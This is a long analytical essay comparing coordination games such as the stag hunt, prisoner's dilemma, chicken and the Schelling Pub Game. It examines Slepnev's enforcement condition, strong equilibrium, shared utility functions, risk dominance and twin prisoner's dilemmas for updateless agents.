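The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet the condition, because the two players get their highest payoffs in different outcomes. Row gets 4 only by defecting while Column cooperates, which leaves Column with 0. Column gets 4 only in the reverse case. Neither player can guarantee 4 alone, since the other can defect and limit them to at most 1.

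Chicken fails too. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve.

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves. Each driver gets 4 in one of them and 1 in the other.

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (Demski, 2020) retells it as the Schelling Pub Game, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Alice and Bob each choose between two pubs, the Xavier and the Yggdrasil. Alice values the Xavier twice as much as the Yggdrasil, and Bob's preference is the reverse. But both care more about company, and each values either pub ten times as much if the other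 person is there.

| | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to the Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice goes to the Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Alice can get 20 only at the Xavier and Bob only at the Yggdrasil, so no outcome gives both of them 20. Demski describes all the game's equilibria as Pareto-optimal, but this is true only of the two pure ones. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 19/27, so they meet only about 42% of the time. Each expects about 7.3, which is less than either would get by meeting at the pub they like less.

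Every shared-utility game passes with the whole group as $C$, because the best joint plan for one player is the best for all.

Sometimes a smaller group is enough. Suppose any three of five hunters can take the stag, and everyone who helps gets 4. A hare is still worth 3, and a failed stag hunt is worth 0. Three hunters who go for the stag get 4 whatever the other two do, so every group of three or more qualifies. These 16 groups don't compete, since all five hunters can go for the stag together. This hunt also takes less trust than one that needs all five. If the others act independently, a hunter should join once each of them is about 54% likely to hunt stag, compared with 93% if everyone is needed.

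The result changes if the hunters have to divide the meat. Suppose the stag is worth 12, split equally among those who hunted it. Three hunters get 4 each, but a fourth would cut every share to 3. The fourth hunter has no reason to join, since a hare is also worth 3, but he still could. The condition requires a guarantee, so no group qualifies. If we relaxed it by assuming that outsiders stay away, any three hunters would qualify, but the five would then have to agree on which three.

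### Ties, lone winners and overlapping groups

The condition is too permissive when payoffs tie. Suppose that in the original stag hunt, a hunter who takes a hare while the other hunts stag gets 4 instead of 3. Both hunters can still reach their highest payoff by hunting stag together, so the pair still meets the condition. But hunting hare now yields 4 if the other hunts stag and 3 if the other hunts hare, while hunting stag yields 4 and 0. Hare is never worse and sometimes better, so a hunter with the slightest doubt about the other should choose it. This game lies exactly on the border between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. A safer version of the condition would also require that each member lose something by deviating from the plan.

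A group can also have just one member. Someone who may divide a cake however they like can enforce their highest utility alone, and if they care only about cake, they keep it all under the rule. Even a game of pure conflict can meet the condition. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) starts from John von Neumann's theorem that every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and all moves are visible has a solution in pure strategies. If such a game can't end in a draw, one player must have a winning strategy, and that player meets the condition alone. The condition can therefore hold even when the players' interests conflict, as long as some of them can get everything they want without help from anyone whose interests differ.

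Groups that share a member cause a more serious problem. Suppose Ann can hunt stag with Bob or with Carol, but not with both. Bob and Carol must each decide whether to wait for her or hunt hare. If Ann joins someone who is waiting, they each get 4. Anyone who goes for the stag without a partner gets 0, and a hare is worth 3.

Ann can enforce 4 each with either Bob or Carol, whatever the third person does. Both pairs meet the condition, but all three together do not, and the rule doesn't choose between the pairs. If Bob and Carol both wait, one of them gets 0. Each should wait only if Ann is at least 75% likely to join them, which can't be true for both. If both think Ann is equally likely to join either of them, waiting has an expected value of 2 for each, so they both hunt hare. Ann foresees this and hunts hare too, so everyone gets 3, although either pair could have enforced 4 each.

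In the comments on his post, Slepnev called tie-breaking a technical assumption that all decision theories use. That description fits Ann's choice, since she does equally well with either partner. But her choice determines which of Bob and Carol gets 4 and which gets 3, so they would disagree about how to make it.

Groups with no members in common can't conflict in this way. If two such groups both qualify, each can carry out its plan whatever the other does, so the plans are compatible and the combined group also qualifies.

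### Common interests and strong equilibrium

Aumann and Sorin's *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989) defines a related class of games. A two-player game has common interests if one pair of payoffs is strictly better for both players than every other pair that can occur. The stag hunt has common interests because both hunters prefer 4, 4 to anything else. In any game with common interests, the two players together meet the enforcement condition. The version of the stag hunt with a tie also meets that condition, but it lacks common interests because a hunter can get 4 by taking a hare while the other waits. The strict inequality in the definition excludes exactly the case in which the no-brainer goes wrong.

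Aumann and Sorin thought that an efficient outcome in games without common interests deserved the name "compromise", since players with common interests have nothing to compromise about. But they found that mistrust can prevent cooperation even when the players' payoffs are identical. Their first example is a shared-utility game in which two players get 2 each for one matching pair of actions, 1 each for the other, and nothing if they fail to match. The outcome worth 1 is also an equilibrium, even if the game is repeated, although it seems obvious that the players should aim for 2.

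When two players with common interests repeat a game many times, both get nearly the best payoff in every pure equilibrium if their beliefs about each other meet two conditions. Each must think there is a small chance that the other is an automaton following a fixed rule that depends only on a limited number of recent moves. For every action, each must also consider it possible that the automaton repeats that action forever.

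The proof is by contradiction. If the players were stuck in a worse equilibrium, one of them could imitate an automaton that always hunts stag. The other would eventually conclude that they were facing the automaton and start hunting stag too. The first player would then gain by deviating, so the worse outcome could not have been an equilibrium. The automaton's short memory matters because the second player has to experiment to find out what they are facing, and wouldn't risk it if a single wrong move could bring endless punishment.

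The result fails for mixed equilibria, even in a game where both players get 1 for one pair of actions and 0 otherwise. Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, reached a similar conclusion for players limited to strategies that a computer could carry out. Players in their model use the early rounds to signal that they intend to cooperate. Neither result applies to a stag hunt played only once.

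Strong equilibrium, which goes back to Aumann (1959), *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*, is more permissive. It extends the Nash equilibrium test from single players to groups, so that no group can change its members' strategies and make all of them better off while the other players keep theirs. Both hunters taking hares is therefore not a strong equilibrium, because both would gain by switching to the stag together. In a shared-utility game, the strong equilibria are exactly the best joint plans, since the whole group would gain by switching from any other plan to a best one.

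| Game | Group that meets the enforcement condition | Common interests? | Strong equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player shared-utility game | Both players | Yes | Every best joint plan |
| Stag hunt | Both players | Yes | Both hunt stag |
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | No | None |
| Chicken | None | No | Either driver dares and the other swerves |
| Schelling Pub Game | None | No | Both at the Xavier, or both at the Yggdrasil |

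If everyone in a game gets their highest utility, the result is a strong equilibrium, because nobody would join a group that wanted to change it. But a strong equilibrium can leave one player far from their highest utility, as in chicken and the Schelling Pub Game. Each of these games has two strong equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better.

Strong equilibrium also explains poorly how hunters come to choose stag. It rules out hare by assuming the hunters can switch together, but the stag hunt is difficult because they have to choose separately.

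### Where bargaining begins

Slepnev meant his condition to mark the limit of what decision theory can settle. He argued that nobody has an incentive to cheat in games that meet it, whereas each player in the prisoner's dilemma does, and a player who cooperates there needs detailed proofs about the other's reasoning to avoid being cheated. He was a little worried that even a perfectly symmetric prisoner's dilemma fails the condition. He suggested leaving that game for a theory of bargaining to solve later, instead of treating it as an edge case of decisions without conflict.

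Slepnev had little hope for such a theory. Demski asked whether Slepnev's proposal amounted to cooperative oracles, which are idealised devices that predict all the players consistently. Slepnev replied that his proposal, unlike the oracles, wasn't an attempt to solve bargaining. He thought that game theory would never reduce to decision theory and that attempts to solve it would lead to a "zoo of solutions" without a clear winner.

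His boundary still lets decision theory cover a reasonable share of real cooperation problems if most of them are stag hunts. Demski had once claimed something close to this, reasoning that real prisoner's dilemmas usually come with a way to enforce cooperation. The players may meet again, care about their reputations, sign contracts or know much about how the others think. In 2020 he went further and argued that most stag hunts are in practice Schelling Pub Games, since they offer several cooperative outcomes that the players rank differently.

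The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this happens. With a 0.6 chance of another round after each one, and only "trigger" and "always defect" to choose from, the players face a stag hunt. Two trigger players get 7.5 each, the highest payoff available, so the game meets the enforcement condition. If the players can also choose "always cooperate", a constant defector who meets a constant cooperator gets $4 \times 2.5 = 10$. Each player's highest payoff is then 10, which they can't both have. Mutual trigger is still an equilibrium worth 7.5 each, but the game no longer meets the condition, which held before only because the players had so few strategies to choose from.

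With the full range of strategies, the players can also enforce unequal deals. In Demski's example, Alice cooperates in only two-thirds of the rounds, expects Bob to cooperate in all of them, and threatens to defect forever if he doesn't. With the payoffs used here, Alice averages $\tfrac{2}{3}(3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(4) = 3\tfrac{1}{3}$ per round and Bob averages 2. Bob accepts this because permanent defection would give him only 1 per round.

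If Alice defects in a fraction $d$ of the rounds while Bob always cooperates, she averages $3 + d$ and he averages $3 - 3d$. Bob does at least as well as under permanent defection until $d$ reaches 2/3, when she gets $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ and he gets 1. Bob could impose the same terms on Alice, and there is a range of deals in between. All of these deals are Pareto-optimal. Aumann's theory of repeated games implies that they are also strong equilibria if the game never ends and the players care only about their long-run average payoffs. The repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore has infinitely many strong equilibria, although the one-shot game has none. If Alice and Bob insist on incompatible deals and each threatens permanent defection, both end up with 1 per round.

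Demski thinks ordinary stag hunts have the same problem because there are usually several stags. Suppose an eastern stag is worth 5 to Row and 4 to Column, and a western stag is worth 4 to Row and 5 to Column. A hunter who goes after either stag alone gets 0, and a hare is worth 3. The enforcement condition fails because Row can get 5 only in the east and Column only in the west. Suppose Row is certain that Column will hunt a stag but has no idea which. Going east is then worth 2.5 to Row and going west is worth 2, so Row should take the hare. In the original stag hunt, certainty that the other hunter would go for a stag was enough to make joining worthwhile.

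This is a strong argument that the condition is fragile, but it doesn't establish that most stag hunts fail it. The best evidence for that broader claim is informal. One reader who reviewed Demski's post took five supposed prisoner's dilemmas from Wikipedia and judged that climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race fit the Schelling Pub Game well. He also counted doping in sport, because athletes and officials have to negotiate the rules, even though each athlete's own choice looks different. He still considered advertising a prisoner's dilemma, partly because the law generally forbids rival companies to collude. These examples suggest that the pattern is common, but five cases judged by one reader can't support a claim about most stag hunts.

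Another reviewer objected to the first step of the argument. If players know the number of rounds, or even an upper limit, they should defect in the last possible round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Since human lives are finite, the reviewer argued, cooperation would never be an equilibrium. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is finite but unknown, as when each round has a fixed chance of being the last. Even with a known number, two trigger players come very close to an equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, a player who deviates can gain at most 1, by defecting in the final round. In a game of 100 rounds, that is 0.01 per round.

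Once players can enforce an agreement, Demski concluded, most problems of collective action become bargaining problems. The hard part is choosing the agreement.

### Updateless players in a conflict

UDT agents can have trouble bargaining when they disagree about which outcome to aim for. Each can act on a commitment it would have wanted to make without having actually made it, but each wants its own commitment to come first. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares their position to writing down decisions on slips of paper with no peeking. Agents using other theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess what the others will do. A UDT agent picks its policy as if it had no such experience.

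*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) makes a similar point about conflicts between advanced AI systems. A player who waits to see the other's demand gives the other a reason to demand a lot. If two updateless players refuse to let their choices depend on each other's demands, they are back in a simultaneous game of chicken.

With the payoffs in the table above, suppose a driver's prior probability that the other will swerve is $s$. Daring has an expected payoff of $4s$ and swerving has $3s + (1 - s) = 2s + 1$, so daring is better if $s$ is above 1/2. If each driver starts with $s = 0.6$, both dare and both get 0, although each chose the best policy given their own prior. Two drivers who knew they were running the same algorithm on the same input would compare 3 for both swerving with 0 for both daring, and would swerve. DiGiovanni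 doubts that different agents will usually be similar enough for this reasoning to apply. Two agents who accept the same decision theory can still have different priors and pay attention to different evidence about each other.

He has the same doubt about a popular remedy, committing to a fair demand and punishing unfair ones in proportion. It works if nearly everyone adopts it and agrees on what is fair, or if the other side adjusts its demand in response. But an agent that fears exploitation has a reason not to adjust.

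The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a procedure for bargainers who disagree about fairness. Each starts from the deal they consider fair, perhaps 100 for each side, and falls back to deals such as 98 for themselves and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. They eventually meet at a deal that wastes a little but avoids a fight, and neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni grants that these properties are attractive but objects that a party who expects the other to back down anyway may refuse to take part, since the procedure would make it safer for the other to demand more.

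DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid the worst conflicts most of the time, but he draws the line between easy and hard problems in a different place from Slepnev. He groups the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, because players in both games can solve the problem by credibly committing to cooperate if and only if the others do. He thinks the hard cases begin with chicken, where the players disagree about which Pareto-optimal outcome to commit to. He adds in a footnote that the prisoner's dilemma can also become a bargaining problem if the players can use a shared random device to choose among unequal outcomes.

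## What happens to each game when the players share one utility function

In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Demski wrote that he generally imagines the stag hunt with one utility function for both hunters, because he didn't think the difference between their utilities was essential to the problem. He thought it was essential to the prisoner's dilemma. Neither he nor Slepnev worked through an example. A simple test is to give both players the average of their two payoffs and see which problems remain. With the payoffs used so far, the result agrees with Demski. Other payoffs can give different results, and even when the stag hunt keeps both its equilibria, averaging removes much of the risk of hunting stag.

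### Averaging the payoffs

If one hunter goes for the stag and the other takes a hare, averaging their payoffs of 0 and 3 gives each of them 1.5. When they make the same choice, their payoffs are already equal, so averaging doesn't change them. Each number in the table is now the payoff to both hunters.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4 | 1.5 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 1.5 | 3 |

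A hunter who alone switches from stag to hare lowers the shared payoff from 4 to 1.5, and one who alone switches from hare to stag lowers it from 3 to 1.5, so both equilibria survive. Slepnev's original rule now covers the game because hunting stag together is the only best joint plan. The hunters don't need his generalisation to groups that can enforce their highest payoffs.

The prisoner's dilemma changes completely.

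| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating now raises the common payoff by 1, whereas in the original game defecting raised a player's own payoff by 1. Cooperation therefore dominates, and the players need neither UDT nor trust to cooperate.

Averaging assumes that the two players' utilities are on the same scale, although the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Doubling Row's unit amounts to giving Row more weight. If Row's payoff has weight $w$ and Column's has weight $1-w$, the mismatched outcomes in the stag hunt are worth $3w$ and $3(1-w)$. Both are below 3 as long as each player has some weight, so both equilibria remain equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mismatched outcomes are worth $4w$ and $4(1-w)$, and cooperation dominates for both players only if $w$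 is between 1/4 and 3/4. With 80% of the weight on Row, the best joint plan is for Column to cooperate while Row defects, which is worth 3.2.

No shared utility function $u$ can produce a prisoner's dilemma, whatever weights or other method we use to construct it. Suppose defection strictly dominated cooperation for both players. Row would prefer to defect when Column defects, so $u(D,D) > u(C,D)$. Column would prefer to defect when Row cooperates, so $u(C,D) > u(C,C)$. Then $u(D,D) > u(C,C)$, so mutual defection would be better than mutual cooperation, but in a prisoner's dilemma it must be worse. This proves Demski's claim that differing utilities are essential to the prisoner's dilemma.

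### Stag hunts and dilemmas that behave differently

His claim about the stag hunt is less general. Recall that $R$ is the payoff when both players cooperate (or hunt stag), $P$ the payoff when both defect (or hunt hare), $T$ the payoff to a lone defector and $S$ the payoff to a lone cooperator. After averaging, both mismatched outcomes are worth $(S+T)/2$, so the worse equilibrium survives only if

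$$P \ge \frac{S+T}{2}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad P - S \ge T - P.$$

The left side of the second inequality is what a hare hunter loses by switching to the stag alone, and the right side is what the other hunter gains from the switch. If a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, the other gains nothing and the bad equilibrium remains. The same is true of Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a stag hunt. Rowing alone tires the rower and benefits neither man, so both could still choose not to row even if each cared about the other as much as himself.

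Suppose hares are scarce, so that hare hunters get in each other's way. Both hunting stag is still worth 4 each and a lone stag hunter still gets 0, but a hare is worth 3.5 to someone hunting it alone and only 1 to each of two hunters. This is a fairly risky stag hunt, since a hunter should go for the stag only if the other is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. Averaging the hunters' utilities makes the mismatched outcomes worth 1.75 to both. If both are hunting hare and one switches to stag, the switcher loses 1 but the other gains 2.5. Stag therefore dominates hare, and the coordination problem disappears because it depended on the hunters having different utilities.

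Some prisoner's dilemmas become stag hunts when the players share the average of their payoffs, so they still pose a coordination problem. For example, if a lone cooperator gets −4 instead of 0, the averaged payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for a mismatch and 1 for mutual defection. A player should then cooperate if the other is at least 25% likely to cooperate.

If the lone defector instead gets 8, a mismatch is worth 4 to both players and mutual cooperation only 3. The encyclopedia calls a prisoner's dilemma "pure" if no pair of independently randomised strategies makes both players better off than mutual cooperation, which in a symmetric game means that $R$ is at least $(S+T)/2$. This game fails that condition, so with shared utility one player should cooperate and the other defect, and they have to settle which. If they can't, their best common policy is to cooperate with probability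 3/4 each, for an average of 3.25.

| Game | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Averaged mismatch | What is left after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | Two equilibria, stag better |
| Stag hunt with scarce hares | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.75 | Stag dominates |
| Original prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Cooperation dominates |
| Dilemma with a heavy loss for the lone cooperator | 3 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Two equilibria, cooperation better |
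| Dilemma with a large gain for the lone defector | 3 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 | One player should cooperate and the other defect |

These exceptions don't seem to depend on finely tuned payoffs. Suppose someone draws the four payoffs at random, each uniformly from the same range, and keeps only the draws that make a prisoner's dilemma. Averaging the two players' payoffs makes cooperation dominant in half of these games, turns a quarter into stag hunts, and turns the other quarter into problems of assigning roles. Among stag hunts drawn the same way, the bad equilibrium survives averaging in five out of six. Real situations don't come from a uniform distribution, so these fractions don't measure how common the exceptions are in practice.

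### How much sharing is needed

Averaging makes each player care about the other's payoff as much as their own. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) studied how much weaker this concern can be while some outcome with the highest total payoff is still a pure equilibrium. They add $\alpha$ times the total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define a game's selfishness level as the smallest $\alpha$ that produces such an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma here, a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 4. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when $2\alpha$ is at least 1, so the selfishness level is 1/2.

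Apt and Schäfer also show that, with $n$ players, adding $\alpha$ times the total has the same effect on equilibria as moving each payoff a fraction

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha n}{1 + \alpha n}$$

of the way towards the average. For this prisoner's dilemma, $\beta$ is 1/2. Halfway to the average, a lone defector gets 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator gets 1, the same as for mutual defection. Anything beyond halfway makes cooperation dominant. The players can therefore remain fairly selfish and still escape the dilemma.

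The stag hunt has a selfishness level of 0, because hunting stag together gives the highest total and is already an equilibrium. But the measure requires only one equilibrium to have the highest total. Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter measure, the amount of sharing at which every equilibrium has the highest total, but set it aside as unpromising because it is so often infinite. In their example, two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise, so both choosing B is an equilibrium however much they care about each other.

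The stricter measure is more useful for Demski's claim. Any $\alpha$ above 1/2 removes mutual defection as an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but no $\alpha$ removes mutual hare from the stag hunt. If only one hunter switches from hare to stag, he lowers his own payoff from 3 to 0 and the total from 6 to 3, so altruism gives him no reason to switch.

With more players, the result depends on how the benefits of cooperation build up. In Apt and Schäfer's $n$-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator loses $c$ and gives $b$ to everyone else, and the selfishness level is $c/(b(n-1)-c)$. With $c=1$ and $b=2$, this is 1 for two players and 1/17 for ten, because each act of cooperation helps more people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that in many tragedies of the commons, cooperation achieves nothing below a threshold. Suppose ten people get 3 each if at least five of them pay 1. If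 nobody else is paying, a player who pays wastes the money, whether they care about themselves or the group. If exactly four others are paying, the fifth should pay in either case. When players are unsure how many others will pay, sharing a utility function makes paying more attractive. A self-interested player should pay only if the chance that exactly four others pay is at least 1/3, while a player who cares about the average should pay if it is at least 1/30.

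At the other extreme, some games have the best total as an equilibrium only when players share utility completely. Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, in which each player chooses what fraction of a resource to use, has an infinite selfishness level. Near the best total, a player who takes slightly more gains roughly in proportion to the extra amount, while the group's loss is proportional to the square of that amount. A player with any remaining self-interest therefore benefits from taking a small enough excess. If players have no self-interest, the best total is an equilibrium, as it must be in any shared-utility game.

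The average is also only one way to combine two payoffs. Apt and Schäfer leave open what happens if players care about whoever does worst. The common payoff would then be the smaller number in each cell, giving 4, 0, 0, 3 for the stag hunt and 3, 0, 0, 1 for the prisoner's dilemma. Both are stag hunts, and every symmetric prisoner's dilemma becomes one under this rule because the lone cooperator's payoff is always the lowest. Any shared utility function removes the dilemma, but whether a coordination problem replaces it depends on the function.

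### What averaging does to the risk

In the original stag hunt, a hunter had to think the other at least 3/4 likely to hunt stag before joining in. If the other hunts stag with probability $q$, the averaged payoffs make stag worth $4q + 1.5(1-q)$ and hare worth $1.5q + 3(1-q)$. They are equal at

$$q = \tfrac{3}{8}.$$

The threshold falls by half, as it does in any symmetric stag hunt in which a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who goes for the stag alone now values the hare that the other brings home, which by itself would lower the threshold to 3/5. A hunter who takes a hare now also minds leaving the other with nothing, which by itself would lower the threshold to 6/11.

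After the second change, hare is no longer a safe choice. It used to yield 3 for certain, and now it yields either 3 or 1.5. The cautious maximin rule selected hare in the original game, but here it ranks the two actions equally because the worst result of either is 1.5.

A different shared utility function would not restore the choice between a safe hare and a risky stag, because that choice requires the hunters to value the same outcome differently. If a hare guaranteed 3 to whoever took it, the outcome in which Row takes a hare and Column waits for the stag would be worth 3 to both players, so Column would risk nothing by waiting.

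Averaging also removes the conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance. In any symmetric two-player, two-action game with shared utility and two matching equilibria, let the equilibria be worth $R$ and $P$, with $R > P$, and a mismatch be worth $m$. Against an opponent equally likely to take either action, the better equilibrium's action has expected utility $(R+m)/2$ and the other has $(P+m)/2$, so the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant too.

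John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general definition of risk dominance gives the same result even without symmetry. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) explains that the definition multiplies what each player would lose by deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the original stag hunt, the products are $1 \times 1 = 1$ for stag and $3 \times 3 = 9$ for hare. After averaging, they are $2.5^2 = 6.25$ for stag and $1.5^2 = 2.25$ for hare. When the players share utilities, deviations from either equilibrium lead to the same two mismatched outcomes, so the players always have more to lose by deviating from the better one.

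This holds however risky the original game was. The riskiest stag hunt in that paper pays 2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −10 for hunting alone. A self-interested player should hunt only if the other player hunts with probability at least 11/12. With averaged payoffs, the threshold is 11/24, still just under one half.

With more hunters, the risk comes back. Suppose all $n$ must take part to catch the stag, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 as before, and that everyone cares about the average. A hunter who gives up a hare costs the group $3/n$ on average. If all the others are hunting stag, the group gets 4, and otherwise it gets nothing in return. If each of the others hunts stag independently with probability $q$, joining them is worthwhile when $4q^{\,n-1}$ is at least $3/n$, or

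$$q \ge \left(\frac{3}{4n}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

| Hunters | Threshold with separate utilities | Threshold with shared utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.95 |

With four or more hunters, someone who thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of hunting stag should take a hare, even though they all share one utility function. Ten hunters with shared utility need as much confidence in each other as two self-interested hunters do.

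Whether this makes hare risk-dominant depends partly on the definition. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) notes that risk dominance has no straightforward extension to many players and describes $p$-dominance as one of the most appealing candidates. An equilibrium is $p$-dominant if each player should play their part whenever they think it at least $p$ likely that all the others will play theirs. For ten hunters with shared utility, joining is worthwhile if there is a 7.5% chance that all nine others are hunting stag, so stag is far less risky than hare by this standard. The two tests disagree because nine independent hunters who are each 50% likely to take part will all turn up only once in 512 hunts on average. If the hunters instead follow a common custom and tend to turn up together or not at all, a small chance that the custom is to hunt stag is enough to make joining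 worthwhile.

### Preserving the incentives

Averaging keeps the value of each outcome to the group but changes what each player has reason to do. A potential function does the reverse. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the idea in 1996, assigned one number to each outcome so that, whenever a single player changes their action, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. For the original stag hunt, these numbers work:

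| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 1 | 0 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0 | 3 |

A hunter who joins the other at the stag raises his payoff from 3 to 4 and the potential from 0 to 1. One who gives up a lone stag hunt for a hare raises both by 3. If the hunters took the potential as their common utility function, each would have the same incentives as in the original game, including the threshold of 3/4. But the best joint plan would be for both to hunt hare, so Slepnev's rule would lead them to the equilibrium they like less. Which equilibrium the rule selects therefore depends on where the shared utility function comes from.

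The potential is higher at the hare equilibrium because a hunter who switches alone loses 3 there and only 1 at the stag equilibrium. It reflects the players' incentives to stay at each equilibrium, not how high their payoffs are there. The prisoner's dilemma also has a potential, with 0 for mutual cooperation, 1 for a mismatch and 2 for mutual defection. This is consistent with the proof that no shared-utility game can be a prisoner's dilemma, because players whose shared utility was the potential would be right to prefer mutual defection.

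Potentials help predict where players who sometimes err end up. Suppose the hunters meet repeatedly and take turns to reconsider. Each usually picks the better reply, and the odds of doing so grow exponentially with the difference in payoff. Under this logit rule, the long-run share of time spent at each outcome is proportional to the exponential of its potential. If each extra unit of payoff multiplies the odds by $e$ (about 2.7), the original hunters spend about 81% of their time both hunting hare and 11% both hunting stag. Hunters with the averaged payoffs, which are themselves the potential, spend 65% of their time both hunting stag and 24% both hunting hare. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* reports that as errors become rarer, only the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-player, two-action game remains stable, which is hare for the original hunters and stag for those with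 averaged payoffs.

Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, splits a game into parts according to whose choices affect the payoffs, and proves that the game has a potential if and only if, in every part, the players whose choices matter have identical payoffs. We can use this split to see what the average adds. Row's payoff in the stag hunt splits into a constant, 2.5, and three other parts.

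- Row's own choice contributes −0.5 for stag and +0.5 for hare.
- Column's choice contributes +1 for stag and −1 for hare.
- The combination contributes +1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't.

The combination contributes the same amounts to Column's payoffs. The part of the stag hunt that rewards coordination is therefore already a shared-utility game, which is good evidence for Demski's view. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, this part is zero. Defecting raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does, so there is nothing to coordinate. Changing the lone cooperator's payoff to −4 adds a reward for matching, and changing the lone defector's payoff to 8 adds a reward for not matching, so averaging leaves a coordination problem in those two dilemmas.

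The potential leaves out the effect of a player's choice on the other player's payoff, while the average of the two players' utilities includes it. Apart from any benefit of matching, a hunter who chooses stag over hare lowers his own payoff by 1 and raises the other hunter's by 2, so hunters who care about both payoffs have a reason to favour stag.

Demski is right, then, that two hunters can share a utility function and still settle on the worse equilibrium. But in the original game, hare is the safe choice and stag the riskier one because the hunters' utilities differ. The shared-utility version therefore loses little as a model of coordination, but it removes much of what makes trust difficult.

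### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Two exact copies of one agent can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its own prison sentence, because they must make the same choice, which rules out the outcomes where one cooperates and the other defects. Averaging the players' utility functions leaves those outcomes possible but changes their value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the argument for players who are merely similar. Suppose that Column matches Row's action with probability $r$, whichever action Row takes. Row then expects $3r$ if Row cooperates and $4(1-r) + r = 4 - 3r$ if Row defects, so cooperating is better if $r$ is above 2/3. In the stag hunt, the same reasoning favours stag only if $r$ is above 3/4, so with these payoffs cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires a lower probability of matching. If Column's choice makes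 a difference of a million dollars to Row and Row's own choice only a thousand, $r$ need be only slightly above one half.

The objection is that Row's choice doesn't cause Column's, so Row gets 1 more by defecting whatever Column does. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if it expected the player to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. According to the encyclopedia, both positions still have committed defenders.

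Slepnev was a little worried that his approach omits the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. It does so because he wanted a rule that doesn't refer to itself. Under most formulations of UDT, an agent considers what would follow if its own algorithm behaved in a certain way, and so takes account of every copy of that algorithm. In a reply under his post, Slepnev instead proposed that players in a shared-utility game follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, however their beliefs change during play. That rule doesn't help two copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma, where only the link between their choices stops each from defecting.

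That link may be fragile. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, an essay on functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, points out that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and that two agents will probably do so differently. When each considers what would happen if its own algorithm gave a different output, it treats the other's choice as unchanged, because the other is running a different algorithm. Each therefore defects, however similar they are.

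An agent could allow for some chance $c$ that the two algorithms are identical. With the payoffs here, cooperating gains 2 if they are and loses 1 if they aren't, so $c$ must be at least 1/3 to justify cooperating. The essay argues that $c$ would be far too small, since there are countless ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link between the algorithms.

The essay's remedy is to use conditional probabilities, as in the calculation with $r$ above. Two agents that approximate the same theory can be good evidence about each other without being identical, so an updateless agent using these probabilities can cooperate with a near-copy. According to the essay, agents with different starting points might not be similar enough even for this. One commenter thought the essay took the rules for modelling algorithms too seriously, since such models are practical tools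 and an agent may choose one that treats near-copies as linked. That is possible, but it doesn't settle how similar two agents must be for such a model to be accurate.

Players don't acquire a common utility function by choosing a policy before they know which side of the game they will play. If Ann always cooperates and Bob always defects, Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 4 whichever side each is given. The essay suggests something like this approach for asymmetric games, but it works there because one policy settles both players' choices.

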